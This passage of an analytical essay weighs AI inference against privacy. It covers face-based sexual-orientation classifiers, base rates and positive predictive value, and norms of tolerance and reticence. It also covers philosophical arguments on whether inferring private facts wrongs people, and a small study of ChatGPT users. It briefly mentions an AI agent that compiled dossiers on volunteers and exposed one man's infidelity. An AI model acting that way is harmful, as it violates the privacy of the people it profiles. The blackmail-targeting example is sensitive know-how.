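The blurred photos showed little beyond the main colors of the face and its immediate background, yet they were as informative as the shape of the face, which counts against the hormone theory. But the critics were also wrong on some points. Leuner found no correlation between sexual orientation and head angle, and the models still worked after controlling for glasses and facial hair. Leuner also ran the models on portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves styled to look stereotypically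 gay and stereotypically straight, and the restyling did not change the labels.

Women were also easier to classify than men in Leuner's data, while the original study found the opposite. Since the results differ this much between two collections of dating photos, they probably depend a good deal on who is in the photos.

Kosinski and Wang count *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) as a second successful replication, though its title agrees with the critics that the signal comes from how people present themselves. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* criticizes the original data because Wang and Kosinski removed some users to balance their groups, using a procedure that left them room for choice. Leuner's result somewhat weakens this objection, since a signal also appeared in photos that Wang and Kosinski had no part in selecting.

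The source of the signal affects whom the model gets wrong. Everyone in the dating-site photos had told the site whom they wanted to meet, and many presumably wanted their appearance to match. A man who hides that he is gay may avoid the cues that the model learned. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified gay men with about 58 percent accuracy from pictures the men had posted of themselves, but only 52 percent from pictures posted by friends. So the published figures probably overstate the models' accuracy on traits that people hide. Kosinski and Wang reply that people make many grooming choices unconsciously, and that they might have to change how they live to avoid the revealing ones.

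Newer work hasn't settled how large the error is. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite a 2024 study in which Kosinski and two colleagues report predicting people's politics from expressionless faces, even after controlling for demographics and self-presentation. This directly addresses the critics' explanation, though for a different trait. The 2026 phone study adds little evidence because so few of its statements concerned sexuality or politics.

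### How a good test can be mostly wrong

Suppose 500 people in a town of 10,000 have some trait, and a test is right 80 percent of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. That accuracy corresponds roughly to an AUC of 0.88 if the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width. The test correctly flags 400 of the 500. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 9,500, or 1,900 people. Of the 2,300 people flagged, only 17 percent have the trait.

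That percentage is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is 5 percent in this town. If half the town had the trait, the same test would flag 4,000 people correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so 80 percent of its flags would be right. Wang and Kosinski's sample was about half gay and half straight. Even a correct figure from such a sample can mislead anyone who applies it to the general population, where the base rate is much lower.

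The holder can also change the result by moving the cutoff or finding a better test.

| Test | Rightly flagged, of 500 | Wrongly flagged, of 9,500 | Share of those flagged who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time for both groups | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Same test with a stricter cutoff | about 125 | 95 | 57% |
| Better test | 400 | 95 | 81% |

The better test identifies as many people with the trait as the first but flags only 1 percent of people without the trait. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would need an AUC of about 0.99, far above any AUC in the studies of Likes or faces.

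The middle row is a problem for skeptics because it requires no better technology, only a user willing to miss most of the people with the trait. Kosinski and Wang give an example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. A classifier that would make many mistakes if used to classify everybody can therefore still be accurate enough for someone who wants only ten people to blackmail.

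Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) raised the base-rate problem in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, soon after the study appeared. According to Leuner, they proposed that a classifier should be able to return "unsure" as a result. This would help an honest user, but it would also help a blackmailer decide which names to remove from a list of targets.

People are bad at making this correction themselves, and a norm of disbelief would have to overcome that habit. Leuner describes a 2010 study by Christopher Olivola and Alexander Todorov in which people assumed that 90 percent of the population was straight but, when guessing from photos, called only 60 percent of the faces straight.

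### Room to deny

A poor test harms the 1,900 people it flags wrongly. It also makes it easier for the 400 it flags correctly to deny the result, because anyone flagged can say the test made a mistake, and about five in six of them would be right.

The better test wrongly flags only 95 people, 1,805 fewer than the less accurate test, but those 95 will find it much harder to shake off the label. People tend to deny an embarrassing trait whether or not they have it, so a listener learns very little from a denial alone and relies on the test's record instead. If everyone flagged denies having the trait, four out of five denials are now false, and the 95 people telling the truth sound just like the rest.

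Deniability also protects people whom no machine has tested. In *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, Vaniver mentions a plush shark that most visitors would take for a toy, but that a trans woman might recognize as a sign that its owner is trans too. The owner can signal to some people without telling everyone, but only while most people don't know the code. A model that will explain any object in a photo lets anyone learn the code and read the shark as a signal, whether or not the owner meant it as one.

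Doubts about an inference protect its subject most among friends, neighbors and colleagues, who may want to be fairly sure before they treat someone differently. Others, such as advertisers, can profit from inferences that are often wrong, because each mistake costs an advertiser only a few cents. In the study of Likes, the prediction of whether a user's parents had separated had an AUC of only 0.60, but the researchers still suggested that it would be "worthwhile for advertisers," according to the Cambridge press release.

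An employer may not need to be sure either. In the town with the poor test, 17 percent of the people flagged have the trait, compared with 1.3 percent of everyone else. A prejudiced employer with plenty of applicants can turn away everyone flagged at little cost to the business, even though most of them don't have the trait. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality might open an investigation on the same 17 percent chance. Leuner counted at least eight countries where the punishment could be death. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that predictions, "even if incorrect," could threaten someone's freedom or life.

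### Tolerance for the wrongly labeled

Acceptance protects people from the harm of a false label about as well as from that of a true one. If a man's friends see nothing wrong with being gay, their mistaken belief that he is gay may lead only to a few confusing conversations. But acceptance helps only if the harm comes from disapproval. If an insurer wrongly marks a healthy woman as likely to become ill, she needs the insurer to correct the guess or stop using it.

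Forbearance can keep people from correcting wrong inferences about them. A colleague who suspects that a man is an alcoholic and tactfully says nothing protects him from gossip. But if the suspicion is wrong, the man never hears of it and can't deny it, so he might prefer a rude question. The problem is greater with companies, since a customer usually has no idea what a company has concluded about her.

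Forgiveness is worst for someone who did nothing wrong. Forgiving an employee for a theft she didn't commit treats her as a thief, and accepting the forgiveness would look like a confession. The amnesty in Halperin's novel makes sense because the lie detector is perfect. If it were right 80 percent of the time, many people would want a hearing first.

### Whether disbelief will last

Disbelieving the inferences is reasonable only while errors are common. There may be a limit to how rare errors can become, because no model can extract information that the data doesn't contain. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that very tall women were overrepresented among lesbians, but guessing that the taller of two women is the lesbian is right only 51 percent of the time. Most lesbians aren't unusually tall, so a more sophisticated use of height wouldn't make the guess more accurate.

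But a holder who collects more kinds of data can get around such a limit. In Wang and Kosinski's study, going from one photo to five raised the AUC for men from 0.81 to 0.91 with the same software. Kosinski and colleagues found that each additional Like helped less than the one before, but an assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and photos can use those as well.

People also have to be selective about what they disbelieve, which is hard when a model states everything in the same confident tone. A model could infer "She has ADHD" from a calendar entry about medication or from the colors of her photos. People who have seen it draw correct conclusions from calendar entries will be inclined to trust the ones it draws from colors. A more durable norm would be to ask what evidence a conclusion rests on, and to dismiss it if the only evidence is that the person resembles other people.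 This would protect the phone owner whom a model called a Democrat, but not the volunteer whose infidelity an agent exposed, because anybody could check the dates of his two relationships.

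## The case for tolerance

When disbelief can't protect someone, the outcome depends on how other people behave once they know. Advocates of tolerance disagree about how people should behave. Vaniver wants people to stop minding harmless secrets, while in an older tradition people may still mind but should keep their disapproval to themselves.

### Why secrecy might fail anyway

Vaniver wrote *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* after Anthropic angered the US Department of War by refusing to allow bulk surveillance of Americans with its models. Vaniver begins by recalling that it once seemed reasonable to call people without warning and to answer whenever the phone rang, until unwanted calls became so common that a ringing phone stopped meaning much. Vaniver thinks expectations of privacy likewise come from past experience, which depended on what people were able to do at the time.

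The case for tolerance has historical support. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026), which draws on Sarah Igo's history of privacy in America, describes a century in which the private sphere grew in some ways and shrank in others, with no consistent principle behind the changes. For example, sex between consenting adults could be a crime well into the twentieth century.

Vaniver then considers what makes a police search reasonable. It should not let officers snoop on innocent people, such as their ex-girlfriends, and it should be likely to turn something up and worth the cost. Reading the phone records of everyone in the Los Angeles area after each murder would fail the last two tests, because nearly all the records would be irrelevant and the public would be paying somebody to read them. But if a model can read them for pennies, it might make sense for the police to look at a hundred times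 as many records as they do now. Snooping would be as much of a worry as before, but cost would no longer be a further reason to limit the search.

The next step in the argument is that some uses of surveillance are too valuable to give up. Technology lets small groups do more damage, which makes it more important to stop them in advance. Vaniver strongly suspects that governments will adopt mass surveillance because of terrorism, conflict between great powers and dangerous individuals. Once it is in place, less important uses will follow.

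If that is right, people can still change what they do with the knowledge. Vaniver wants surveillance of the officials who run the surveillance, and immigration rules that American cities would be willing to help enforce. The proposal that Vaniver calls the most controversial is to "become comfortable with benign deviancy" and "align criminal standards with actual behavior." Benign deviancy is harmless conduct that breaks a norm or a law, such as driving 20 miles an hour over the speed limit when the surrounding traffic is doing the same.

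Drivers put up with an unrealistic speed limit because the police stop so few of them. If a tracking system recorded every car, the government would have to fine nearly everybody or let officials choose whom to fine, which would give them a pretext for punishing anyone they disliked. Legislators could avoid both problems by raising the limit. Many other rules are bearable only because officials enforce them inconsistently, and Vaniver's argument implies that lawmakers should rewrite them before enforcement becomes easy.

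Vaniver expects harmless deviance to turn out much more common than it seems. One reader connects this with "social dark matter," Duncan Sabien's term for things that are common but rarely seen because people hide them. The reader expects exposure to lead to more acceptance eventually, though with difficulty along the way. Vaniver believes this happened with homosexuality, a claim that has to be checked against historical evidence. Knowing people's sexual orientation can also spare them and others false hope. Vaniver wasted a lot of hope on straight men, and a few straight women had similar hopes for Vaniver.

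### Doubts about the camel

Another reader asked why surveillance in one area should remove the legal and cultural barriers to it in another. Vaniver's own discussion of warrants suggests it doesn't have to. American police are able to get a suspect's phone records but need permission to look at them, so a society can allow a search for a murderer while forbidding the same search when the motive is curiosity.

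The conclusion could be true even if this step is weak. The agent that wrote dossiers on volunteers needed only sources anyone can query, so an employer or a former partner doesn't have to wait for the state to build and share a surveillance system.

A third reader found the essay "a bit inevitabilist" and asked whether people want to live in a world where anyone can easily find out anything about anyone. Another reader wanted to keep "some sand in the gears" of government, to limit the damage when it does the wrong thing. Vaniver replied that slow governments won't survive fast technology, and noted that people had been discussing the dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) for about two years without any ban. That reader answered that a fast government is no more likely to be right. The dispute matters for tolerance because Vaniver's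 plan depends on lawmakers relaxing bad laws at about the time they gain the power to enforce them fully, and Vaniver doesn't explain in the essay why they would.

Vaniver's last piece of advice is to "start behaving as if you're being watched." Jeff Kaufman gave a milder version in *Preparing for Less Privacy* (2023). He grants that people have very good reasons to keep some things secret and that losing privacy does harm, but he thinks relying on secrecy is very risky. For example, cars had license plates for a century before anyone could practically use them to build a detailed record of traffic. So Kaufman treats even nominally private things as if they might become public, and he habitually publishes things to make this less of a burden.

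The advice comes too late for anything people have already done. One reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* noted that software may soon connect people to every post they ever made under a pseudonym. Another warned that opinions people proudly share now could be taboo in 15 years. A third found the advice itself chilling, because a totalitarian government can suppress isolated dissenters much more easily than a group that has had time to organize in secret.

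Acting as if watched also works against acceptance. People who do it will hide harmless deviance better, so others won't find out how common it is. Kaufman's habit of openness avoids this problem, but it is less risky for him than for someone whose secret could end a marriage or a career.

### Restraint in judging and sharing

Adrian Kwek asks less of people in *AI can uncover others' secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Since October 1, 2026, Maryland has banned food retailers from using consumers' personal data to charge them different prices. Kwek expects such laws to become more common, but he thinks privacy cannot depend on regulation alone. He argues that now that AI can work out what people have kept to themselves, their privacy depends partly on how others treat the results.

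Solove thinks privacy laws are "in a bind" over inference and have no easy escape, which is one reason to look beyond the law. Another is that the law can't control private judgments. Even a perfect statute that stopped a grocer from charging a pregnant woman more would not stop her cousin from thinking less of her.

A person can show one of the two kinds of restraint in Kwek's title without the other. Someone might tell friends about a colleague's illness so that they can help, without judging the colleague, or might tell no one but quietly think less of the colleague. People are not very good at resisting the urge to share, even though sharing is easier to notice than judging.

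In *When private chats go public* (Elliott, 2026), Bethany Elliott describes texting a close friend that all the attractive men were taken. The friend replied with a screenshot of the message and admitted that she had been saving their conversations for years as material for a novel, in which Elliott would be a character. Elliott discusses this alongside cases in which messages sent years ago have destroyed people's lives. The friend didn't use AI, but a model could infer things from an archive like hers that neither woman ever wrote down.

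Restraint also becomes less reliable as more people need to show it. If each of 50 acquaintances is 98 percent likely to keep a secret, and they decide independently, the chance that all 50 keep it is only 36 percent. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accuses technology companies of increasing the number of people who need to show restraint. He writes that privacy has always been "a team sport," but that companies are pushing privacy choices further into the physical world, where they involve strangers, colleagues, family and friends. On this view, appealing to everybody's good manners can place too little responsibility on the companies.

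### Civil inattention

People already show strangers this kind of restraint, usually without thinking about it. The sociologist Erving Goffman called it civil inattention in *Behavior in Public Places* (1963). *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005) summarizes his description of two pedestrians who don't know each other approaching on a sidewalk. Each takes a quick, open glance from a proper distance, then looks down and looks up again only as they pass. They avoid a look of recognition, which would invite contact, as well as a look of distrust or hatred.

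The first glance matters as much as looking away, because it shows that the pedestrians have noticed each other. By looking away, they show that they don't mean to pry. This takes some effort, particularly in an elevator, where strangers stand too close together to withdraw.

People have always been able to practice civil inattention toward someone they have learned something about. A pedestrian who passes a man in tears, for example, knows that he is upset and leaves him alone. Goffman's *Stigma*, published the same year, covers harder cases, such as meeting someone with a disfigured face. Other people tactfully act as if they had noticed nothing, the person plays along, and the conversation can proceed. Goffman called people whose stigma is already evident "discredited" and people who could still be exposed "discreditable". A woman with an illness she has told nobody about is discreditable.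 Once others can infer the illness, she no longer knows which group she is in, because she can't tell whether they have inferred it.

The comparison with the sidewalk fails here because pedestrians can see each other look away, which gives them some reassurance, and can object to a stare. A woman whose neighbor spent an hour last night asking an AI assistant about her gets the same polite nod in the morning as she would have if he hadn't, so she can't tell from his civil inattention on the sidewalk whether there is anything to object to.

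### Nagel's defense of reticence

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that people also need such restraint among friends and colleagues and in public life. He published the essay "Concealment and Exposure" in 1998, when Americans were learning details of President Bill Clinton's sexual encounters with Monica Lewinsky.

D'Arcy (2005) sets out Nagel's argument in a review of *Concealment and Exposure*, the book in which Nagel reprinted the essay. Nagel starts from "the sheer chaotic, tropical luxuriance of the inner life." People have so many thoughts and desires that they couldn't deal with one another if all of these were on display. So they hold most of them back, and when something shows anyway, others tactfully decline to acknowledge it. Nagel doesn't regard this as dishonest, because everybody knows the convention and expects others to follow it. Without it, private material would spill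 into public life and cause endless quarrels and hurt feelings. People would also start to police their own thoughts, because the public would be prying into them.

The restraint has to be mutual. *To See and Be Seen* (2018), an article about the law on voyeurism and indecent exposure, cites Nagel on this point and treats the two offenses as complementary. A voyeur watches what people have not agreed to show, while an exhibitionist forces on them a sight they have not agreed to see. Nagel would presumably dislike a machine that compiles dossiers on everyone, and he might also dislike Kaufman's habit of publishing things.

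Vaniver and Nagel both want people to live peacefully with one another's oddities, but they disagree about exposure. Vaniver hopes it will become harmless once people stop disapproving. Nagel (2002) argues in *Concealment and Exposure* that exposure is damaging even when nobody disapproves, because people need some control over their public self and lose it when others can see past that self, however kindly. This would explain why some of Target's customers minded its guesses about pregnancy.

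Nagel and Vaniver also disagree about how to treat other people's opinions. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Nagel on Concealment and Exposure*, describes Nagel's ideal as a civility in which liberals leave illiberal private attitudes alone and don't try to replace them by filling the culture with liberal moralizing. Suppose a man's colleague believes that homosexuality is wrong, and learns from a model that the man is gay. Vaniver would like the colleague to change his mind, so that tact would no longer be needed. Nagel would ask the colleague to say nothing and work with the man as before, and would ask everybody else not to campaign against the colleague's private beliefs.

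People can practice forbearance without agreeing, so it could work next week in a town where acceptance would take a generation. But it can delay acceptance. If gay people are reticent and their neighbors are tactful, nobody discovers how many gay people there are or how ordinary most of them are, and Vaniver is counting on that discovery. A society can't fully pursue both forbearance and acceptance for the same trait at the same time.

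D'Arcy raises the harder objection that if liberals protect private attitudes, they also protect a sexist employer's hostility toward the women who work for him. Gardner's reading of Nagel suggests an answer, since he insists that Nagel does not protect injustices that people inflict in private. Nagel thought that the important political battles were "about how people are required to treat each other." The employer may think what he likes about women, but he may not underpay them because of it. The distinction is clear in principle, but in practice nobody can separate the employer's opinion from his decision.

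### Learning to discount the past

People can keep quiet about someone's old misconduct and still hold it against them. In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of information policy, considered whether people could learn to stop holding it against them. He worried that computers had made remembering easier than forgetting. One of his examples was a trainee teacher who was denied her certificate over an online photo captioned "Drunken Pirate." Another was a psychotherapist who was refused entry to the United States because a border guard had found an article in which he described taking LSD decades earlier.

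Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* separates two kinds of harm. One is a harm of power, because institutions know far more about individuals than individuals know about them. The other is a harm of time, because old facts keep affecting present decisions. Blanchette, an information scholar who reviewed the book, says it examines three pairs of remedies, which Stevenson (2010) names in another review.

| Who or what has to change | Remedy for the harm of power | Remedy for the harm of time |
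|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Digital abstinence: share less | Cognitive adjustment: disregard old information |
| Law | Privacy rights | Information ecology: seal or delete some records |
| Technology | Software that enforces people's privacy choices | Perfect contextualization: store each fact with its full background |

Cognitive adjustment means learning to discount someone's old actions and focus on recent ones. Its effects resemble those of forgiveness, but it is less demanding because it only requires treating a past wrong as out of date, whereas a person who forgives still has to think about the wrong.

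Mayer-Schönberger's account of memory gives reason to doubt that people could ignore old information. He regards forgetting as one of humanity's most basic mental mechanisms, which people use to generalize and to look past particular details. Forgetting took no effort for thousands of years, so people have had little practice at ignoring a vivid record. Even if they succeeded, they would only have dealt with the harm caused by records that last too long. An insurer that ignored everything older than five years would still know far more about its customers than they knew about it.

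His own proposal was to give information an expiration date. When users saved a file, they would have to say how long to keep it, much as they now choose its name. Stevenson, writing for records managers, noted that some in her profession would be annoyed to see their ordinary retention schedules presented as a new idea.

One reviewer wrote that people were already adjusting to the glut of information, and that some were thriving on it, but expected a painful period before societies became more tolerant of people's foibles. Blanchette doubted that digital memory was as perfect as Mayer-Schönberger feared, because file formats become obsolete, hard drives fail, and people make and keep records partly in order to forget the rest. That was a fair point about old disks in 2009, but it is less reassuring now that an AI agent can find two dates in separate places and work out what they imply.

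In *The CyberArt of Forgetting* (2010), a review for Jotwell, Herbert Burkert, a friend of Mayer-Schönberger's, offered a way to decide when adjustment is the right response. He observes that laws and customs rest on unspoken assumptions about what is possible. When technology removes a limit, people have to ask why they had accepted it. If they valued what the limit protected, they should look for another way to protect it. If they accepted it only because they had no choice, they should change the rules and accept the new situation.

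By this test, Vaniver is probably right about speed limits. Few people valued the inefficiency of the traffic police except as a way around a limit that nobody respected. Burkert's first answer fits medical secrecy better, because people wanted their illnesses kept private and went to some trouble to arrange it.

Inference can also hide the age of the evidence, a problem that didn't arise with the stored records discussed in *Delete*. People can discount a photo dated 2005, but if a model merely reports that a job applicant "has a history of depression," they can't tell whether the evidence is from last month or from college. An expiration date doesn't solve this, because the model can draw the conclusion today from records that nobody thought worth deleting.

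### What keeps a norm in place

Each proposal so far depends on people doing what they should. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explained when they can be expected to do so. For a social norm to exist, enough people have to know the rule and recognize the situations it covers. They must also prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others expect the same of them, and may disapprove if they don't. Someone who would follow the rule whatever others did or thought has a personal moral conviction and doesn't need a norm.

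Suppose Martin's AI assistant reads his messages and tells him that Priya, an acquaintance, probably has multiple sclerosis. She has written to him about numb hands and tiredness, and has twice turned down lunch because of appointments near a neurology clinic. She has told nobody about a diagnosis. Under a norm of tolerance, people should not mention an illness that someone has not disclosed to them, tell others about it or act on it.

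Martin and Priya are at the same dinner that evening. Martin has to recognize that the rule applies, and he probably does, since manners about illness are much older than AI. He might still be tempted to think that a guess from software isn't a secret he has to keep. He also has to expect other people to follow the rule, and he does, because he has hardly ever heard a guest announce another guest's illness at the many dinners he has been to. Finally, he has to expect disapproval if he breaks it, and he can picture the silence, Priya's face and the host's annoyance. All of Bicchieri's conditions hold, so he talks about something else.

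A month later, Priya applies for a job on Martin's team. He worries about sick leave and leaves her off the shortlist. He may know that the rule covers this. But he has never watched another manager decide whether to use such a guess, and if he suspects that most of them do, he may feel foolish for being the exception. He doesn't expect disapproval, because nobody else knows what he knows. He doesn't even have to admit his reason to himself, since another candidate usually looks slightly better on paper.

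Between gossip at a dinner and a silent rejection, there are breaches that a few people can see.

| What Martin does | Who can see that he broke the rule | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the illness at dinner | Everyone at the table, including Priya | Embarrassment and open disapproval |
| Messages one friend about it | The friend | A rebuke, or the friend passes it on |
| Asks his assistant for more evidence | Nobody | None |
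| Leaves Priya off the shortlist | Nobody, since a rejection looks the same whatever the reason | None |

The 2004 talk *Healthier small groups* describes the same effect in something as minor as whispering. When two people in a room start a side conversation, the rest of the group can see them, which usually keeps it short. In an online group chat, two members can message each other privately without the others noticing, and the speaker observes that this doesn't even feel impolite. People want to be polite in both settings, so the difference is in what the others can see.

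Hidden breaches affect Bicchieri's first condition by making everyone overestimate how well the norm is working, and some people will follow it for that reason. But one exposed case can make people suspect that everybody has been cheating. Elliott's friend had been saving screenshots for years before she admitted it. If she had kept quiet, Elliott would have gone on believing that her friends didn't do such things. After the confession, Elliott could reasonably wonder about her other friends.

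Making more breaches visible would help, and David Brin proposes to do this by letting citizens watch those who watch them. Martin's company could also record what his assistant told him, though somebody would have to read the record. For now, Priya is well protected against gossip but not against the hiring decision, which would harm her most. Martin could be kind and discreet about her illness for the rest of his life, and she might even think of him as a friend, but she can't learn much from the rejection because employers turn down most applicants anyway.

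## The case for forbidding some inferences

Martin could not have held Priya's illness against her if his assistant had never inferred it. A rule against inferring illnesses would have protected her no matter how intolerant he was, and she would not have needed to find out why he rejected her. Some philosophers go further and claim that drawing a conclusion about someone can wrong them even if nobody acts on it.

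In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) find it conceivable that an AI could violate a woman's privacy "merely by thinking." For example, it could use ordinary photos of her clothed to visualize her naked, or use her public behavior to build a detailed, accurate model of her inner thoughts. They offer this very tentatively, in a long list of propositions they are not ready to endorse, and don't argue for it beyond these examples.

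The examples raise different worries. A nude image made from clothed photos is largely invented, and the woman would probably object to it even if it looked nothing like her. The model of her thoughts is disturbing because it is accurate. Philosophers who write about inference mostly discuss the second kind of case, where someone reasons correctly from what a person has let others see.

### Reasoning from public information

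In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed to be having a hard time. Radar did not inform the people whose tweets it scanned. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it permanently withdrew the app nine days after the launch, following a petition and considerable anger.

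In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) trace the charity's reasoning to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In 1975 she argued that someone who leaves a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it, even by accident, has waived the right to keep it private. By the same logic, they have also waived the right to keep private anything a visitor can work out from the picture.

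Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident. A driver who leaves the keys in the car still owns the car. If the neighbors are having a loud, personal argument, you may be unable to avoid hearing it, but you can try not to follow the details, and you can avoid repeating them.

Rumbold and Wilson apply this to inference with the story of Annabel, a famous actress who hides a rare genetic disorder. To encourage others to donate DNA for research, she posts her genetic code online under her name, without realizing that a specialist could diagnose her from it. A researcher called Brian makes the diagnosis and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so Rumbold and Wilson conclude that Brian violated her right to privacy.

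In the harder version, Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces the disorder from her anecdotes but tells nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept the uncomfortable conclusion that if Holmes knows she is hiding something, he infringes her right just by trying to work out what it is.

They limit this duty in several ways. People have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing. For example, a guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin knows at once that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. The duty also applies only if the guest has reason to think the friend wants the fact kept private, and stronger reasons can override it, as when a detective investigates a suspect. On this view, Martin did nothing wrong by reading what his assistant told him about Priya, but he would have wronged her by asking it for more evidence, even if he had then shortlisted her.

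### The objection from freedom to reason

Mainz (2022) defends the opposite view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. He argues that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy, and he calls this the Inference Principle. In his first example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realizing that this means his kidneys don't work properly. Tom can't help knowing what dialysis is for, and it would be odd to accuse him of violating Smith's privacy.

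The argument resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. If Tom was entitled to both premises and reasoned correctly, Mainz can't see what Tom did wrong. Mainz also relies on Thomson's view that people can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but not by simply knowing something.

Mainz then tries to show that Rumbold and Wilson's view leads to absurd duties. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, and his neighbor Jones wants to keep his politics private but loves talking about his truck. If Tim can't help inferring how Jones votes, then on their view he seems to have some duty to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking. Rumbold and Wilson could say that the duty lapses when it becomes too burdensome, but Mainz finds this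 hard to reconcile with the importance they give to privacy.

Lauritz Munch, another philosopher, doubts that inference deserves this special treatment. Mainz describes Munch's "symmetry thesis" as the view that, for privacy, learning a fact by statistical inference is no different from learning it with an X-ray device. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues that privacy rights plausibly limit statistical inferences of the form "most Fs are Gs, this person is an F, so this person is probably a G." He also defends the possibility that privacy rights bear directly on what people ought to believe, though only if some disputed claims about knowledge are true. This is part of a wider debate about whether beliefs can wrong people. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) uses "doxastic wronging" for the idea that morality can bear on a belief because beliefs help make up our relationships with one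 another.

Mainz would reply that the X-ray user looks at something without permission, while the person doing statistics starts with facts he was entitled to have. That difference matters, but it protects fewer inferences than it seems to. Mainz concedes that companies and governments have obtained much of their personal data illegitimately. In a footnote he considers a Tom who asks about the dialysis to draw the conclusion, knowing that Smith doesn't see it coming and would object. He suggests that this Tom may have obtained the information by deception. Target came close to this when it kept recording purchases after building its pregnancy model. So someone can accept the Inference Principle and still condemn Target.

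### Whether the objection covers machines

The objection is strongest when applied to human minds. People can't choose what to believe, and a rule against private thoughts would be oppressive and unenforceable. People also constantly guess what others are thinking. *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy* argues that a right against involuntary brain-scanning is hard to define without also condemning this ordinary mind reading.

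By contrast, a company that scores ten million customers for depression has to choose the trait, build the model and run it, and it could decline to do so without ignoring anything it had already noticed. The result is a file that others can copy, search and sell. A ban on making that file restricts conduct, much as a ban on photographing people in changing rooms does, and leaves everyone free to think what they like.

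Mainz thinks his case is stronger when a machine makes the inference. If Tim's computer calculates that Jones votes Republican, Tim has inferred nothing in his own mind, so even someone who believes that thoughts can violate rights should accept that Tim hasn't violated Jones's. But Rumbold and Wilson object to trying to find out, and Tim does that when he asks the computer how Jones votes. Mainz can insist that asking is legitimate, but that assumes the point in dispute.

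An AI might one day have a mind with its own claim to freedom of thought. Bostrom and Shulman take that possibility seriously but think this freedom would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech.

An AI may also infer something about a person without any human learning it. Target's software could in principle score a customer and mail her a coupon without any employee seeing her name. In *Algorithms and the Privacy Torts*, Nielsen (2025) surveyed recent American privacy lawsuits and found that courts treat algorithms as able to act but not to see, so showing private facts to software does not count as making them public. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch argues that the US National Security Agency might have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy.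 If he is right, a machine's inference might wrong someone even if no human ever reads it.

General-purpose assistants are the difficult case. Martin's assistant had to read Priya's messages to arrange a lunch, and it may connect numb hands with a neurology clinic as automatically as the dinner guest notices that the coq au vin is bad. A rule that forbids people to request, report or store such a conclusion would make more sense than one that forbids the software to reach it.

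### What people mind about inferences

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They picked half themselves, and the software chose the rest from those it scored as most sensitive. The average comfort rating for the 215 inferences was 4 out of 5, and participants were more curious than upset.

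Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average comfort rating, 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. When the model inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to draw it from what she had typed. Participants disliked 22 inferences that they thought were wrong and 15 that they thought were right.

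Participants' comfort depended more on who would receive the inference than on anything else the researchers measured about access. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside services acted on it. One participant reasoned that he had accepted some loss of privacy in exchange for help with writing emails, but had made no such agreement with an advertiser.

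These results support limits on sharing inferences more than a ban on making them. But the study had only 18 participants, who knew a lot about AI and had all chosen to use ChatGPT, 15 of them daily. Averages are also a poor guide to the people an inference rule is meant to protect. One participant felt violated by an inference that connected legal records with gender identity, and mentioned the current political climate. A rule could be worth having to protect that person even if the other 17 didn't care.

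In *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* (2024), Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American adults how comfortable they were with 28 advertising topics, from bicycles to eating disorder treatment. Comfort varied gradually, with no clear line between sensitive and ordinary topics. Relevance made people more comfortable with some ads and less comfortable with others, so a company can't assume that customers will welcome an accurate guess. The survey covered only ads, and people might feel differently about a conclusion that is stored but not used. Still, the results suggest that a fixed legal list of sensitive traits will match people's wishes only roughly.

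### Europe's rules

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organizations from processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, politics, religion or union membership, or data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public." Article 9 mostly leaves out past conduct, although Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions.

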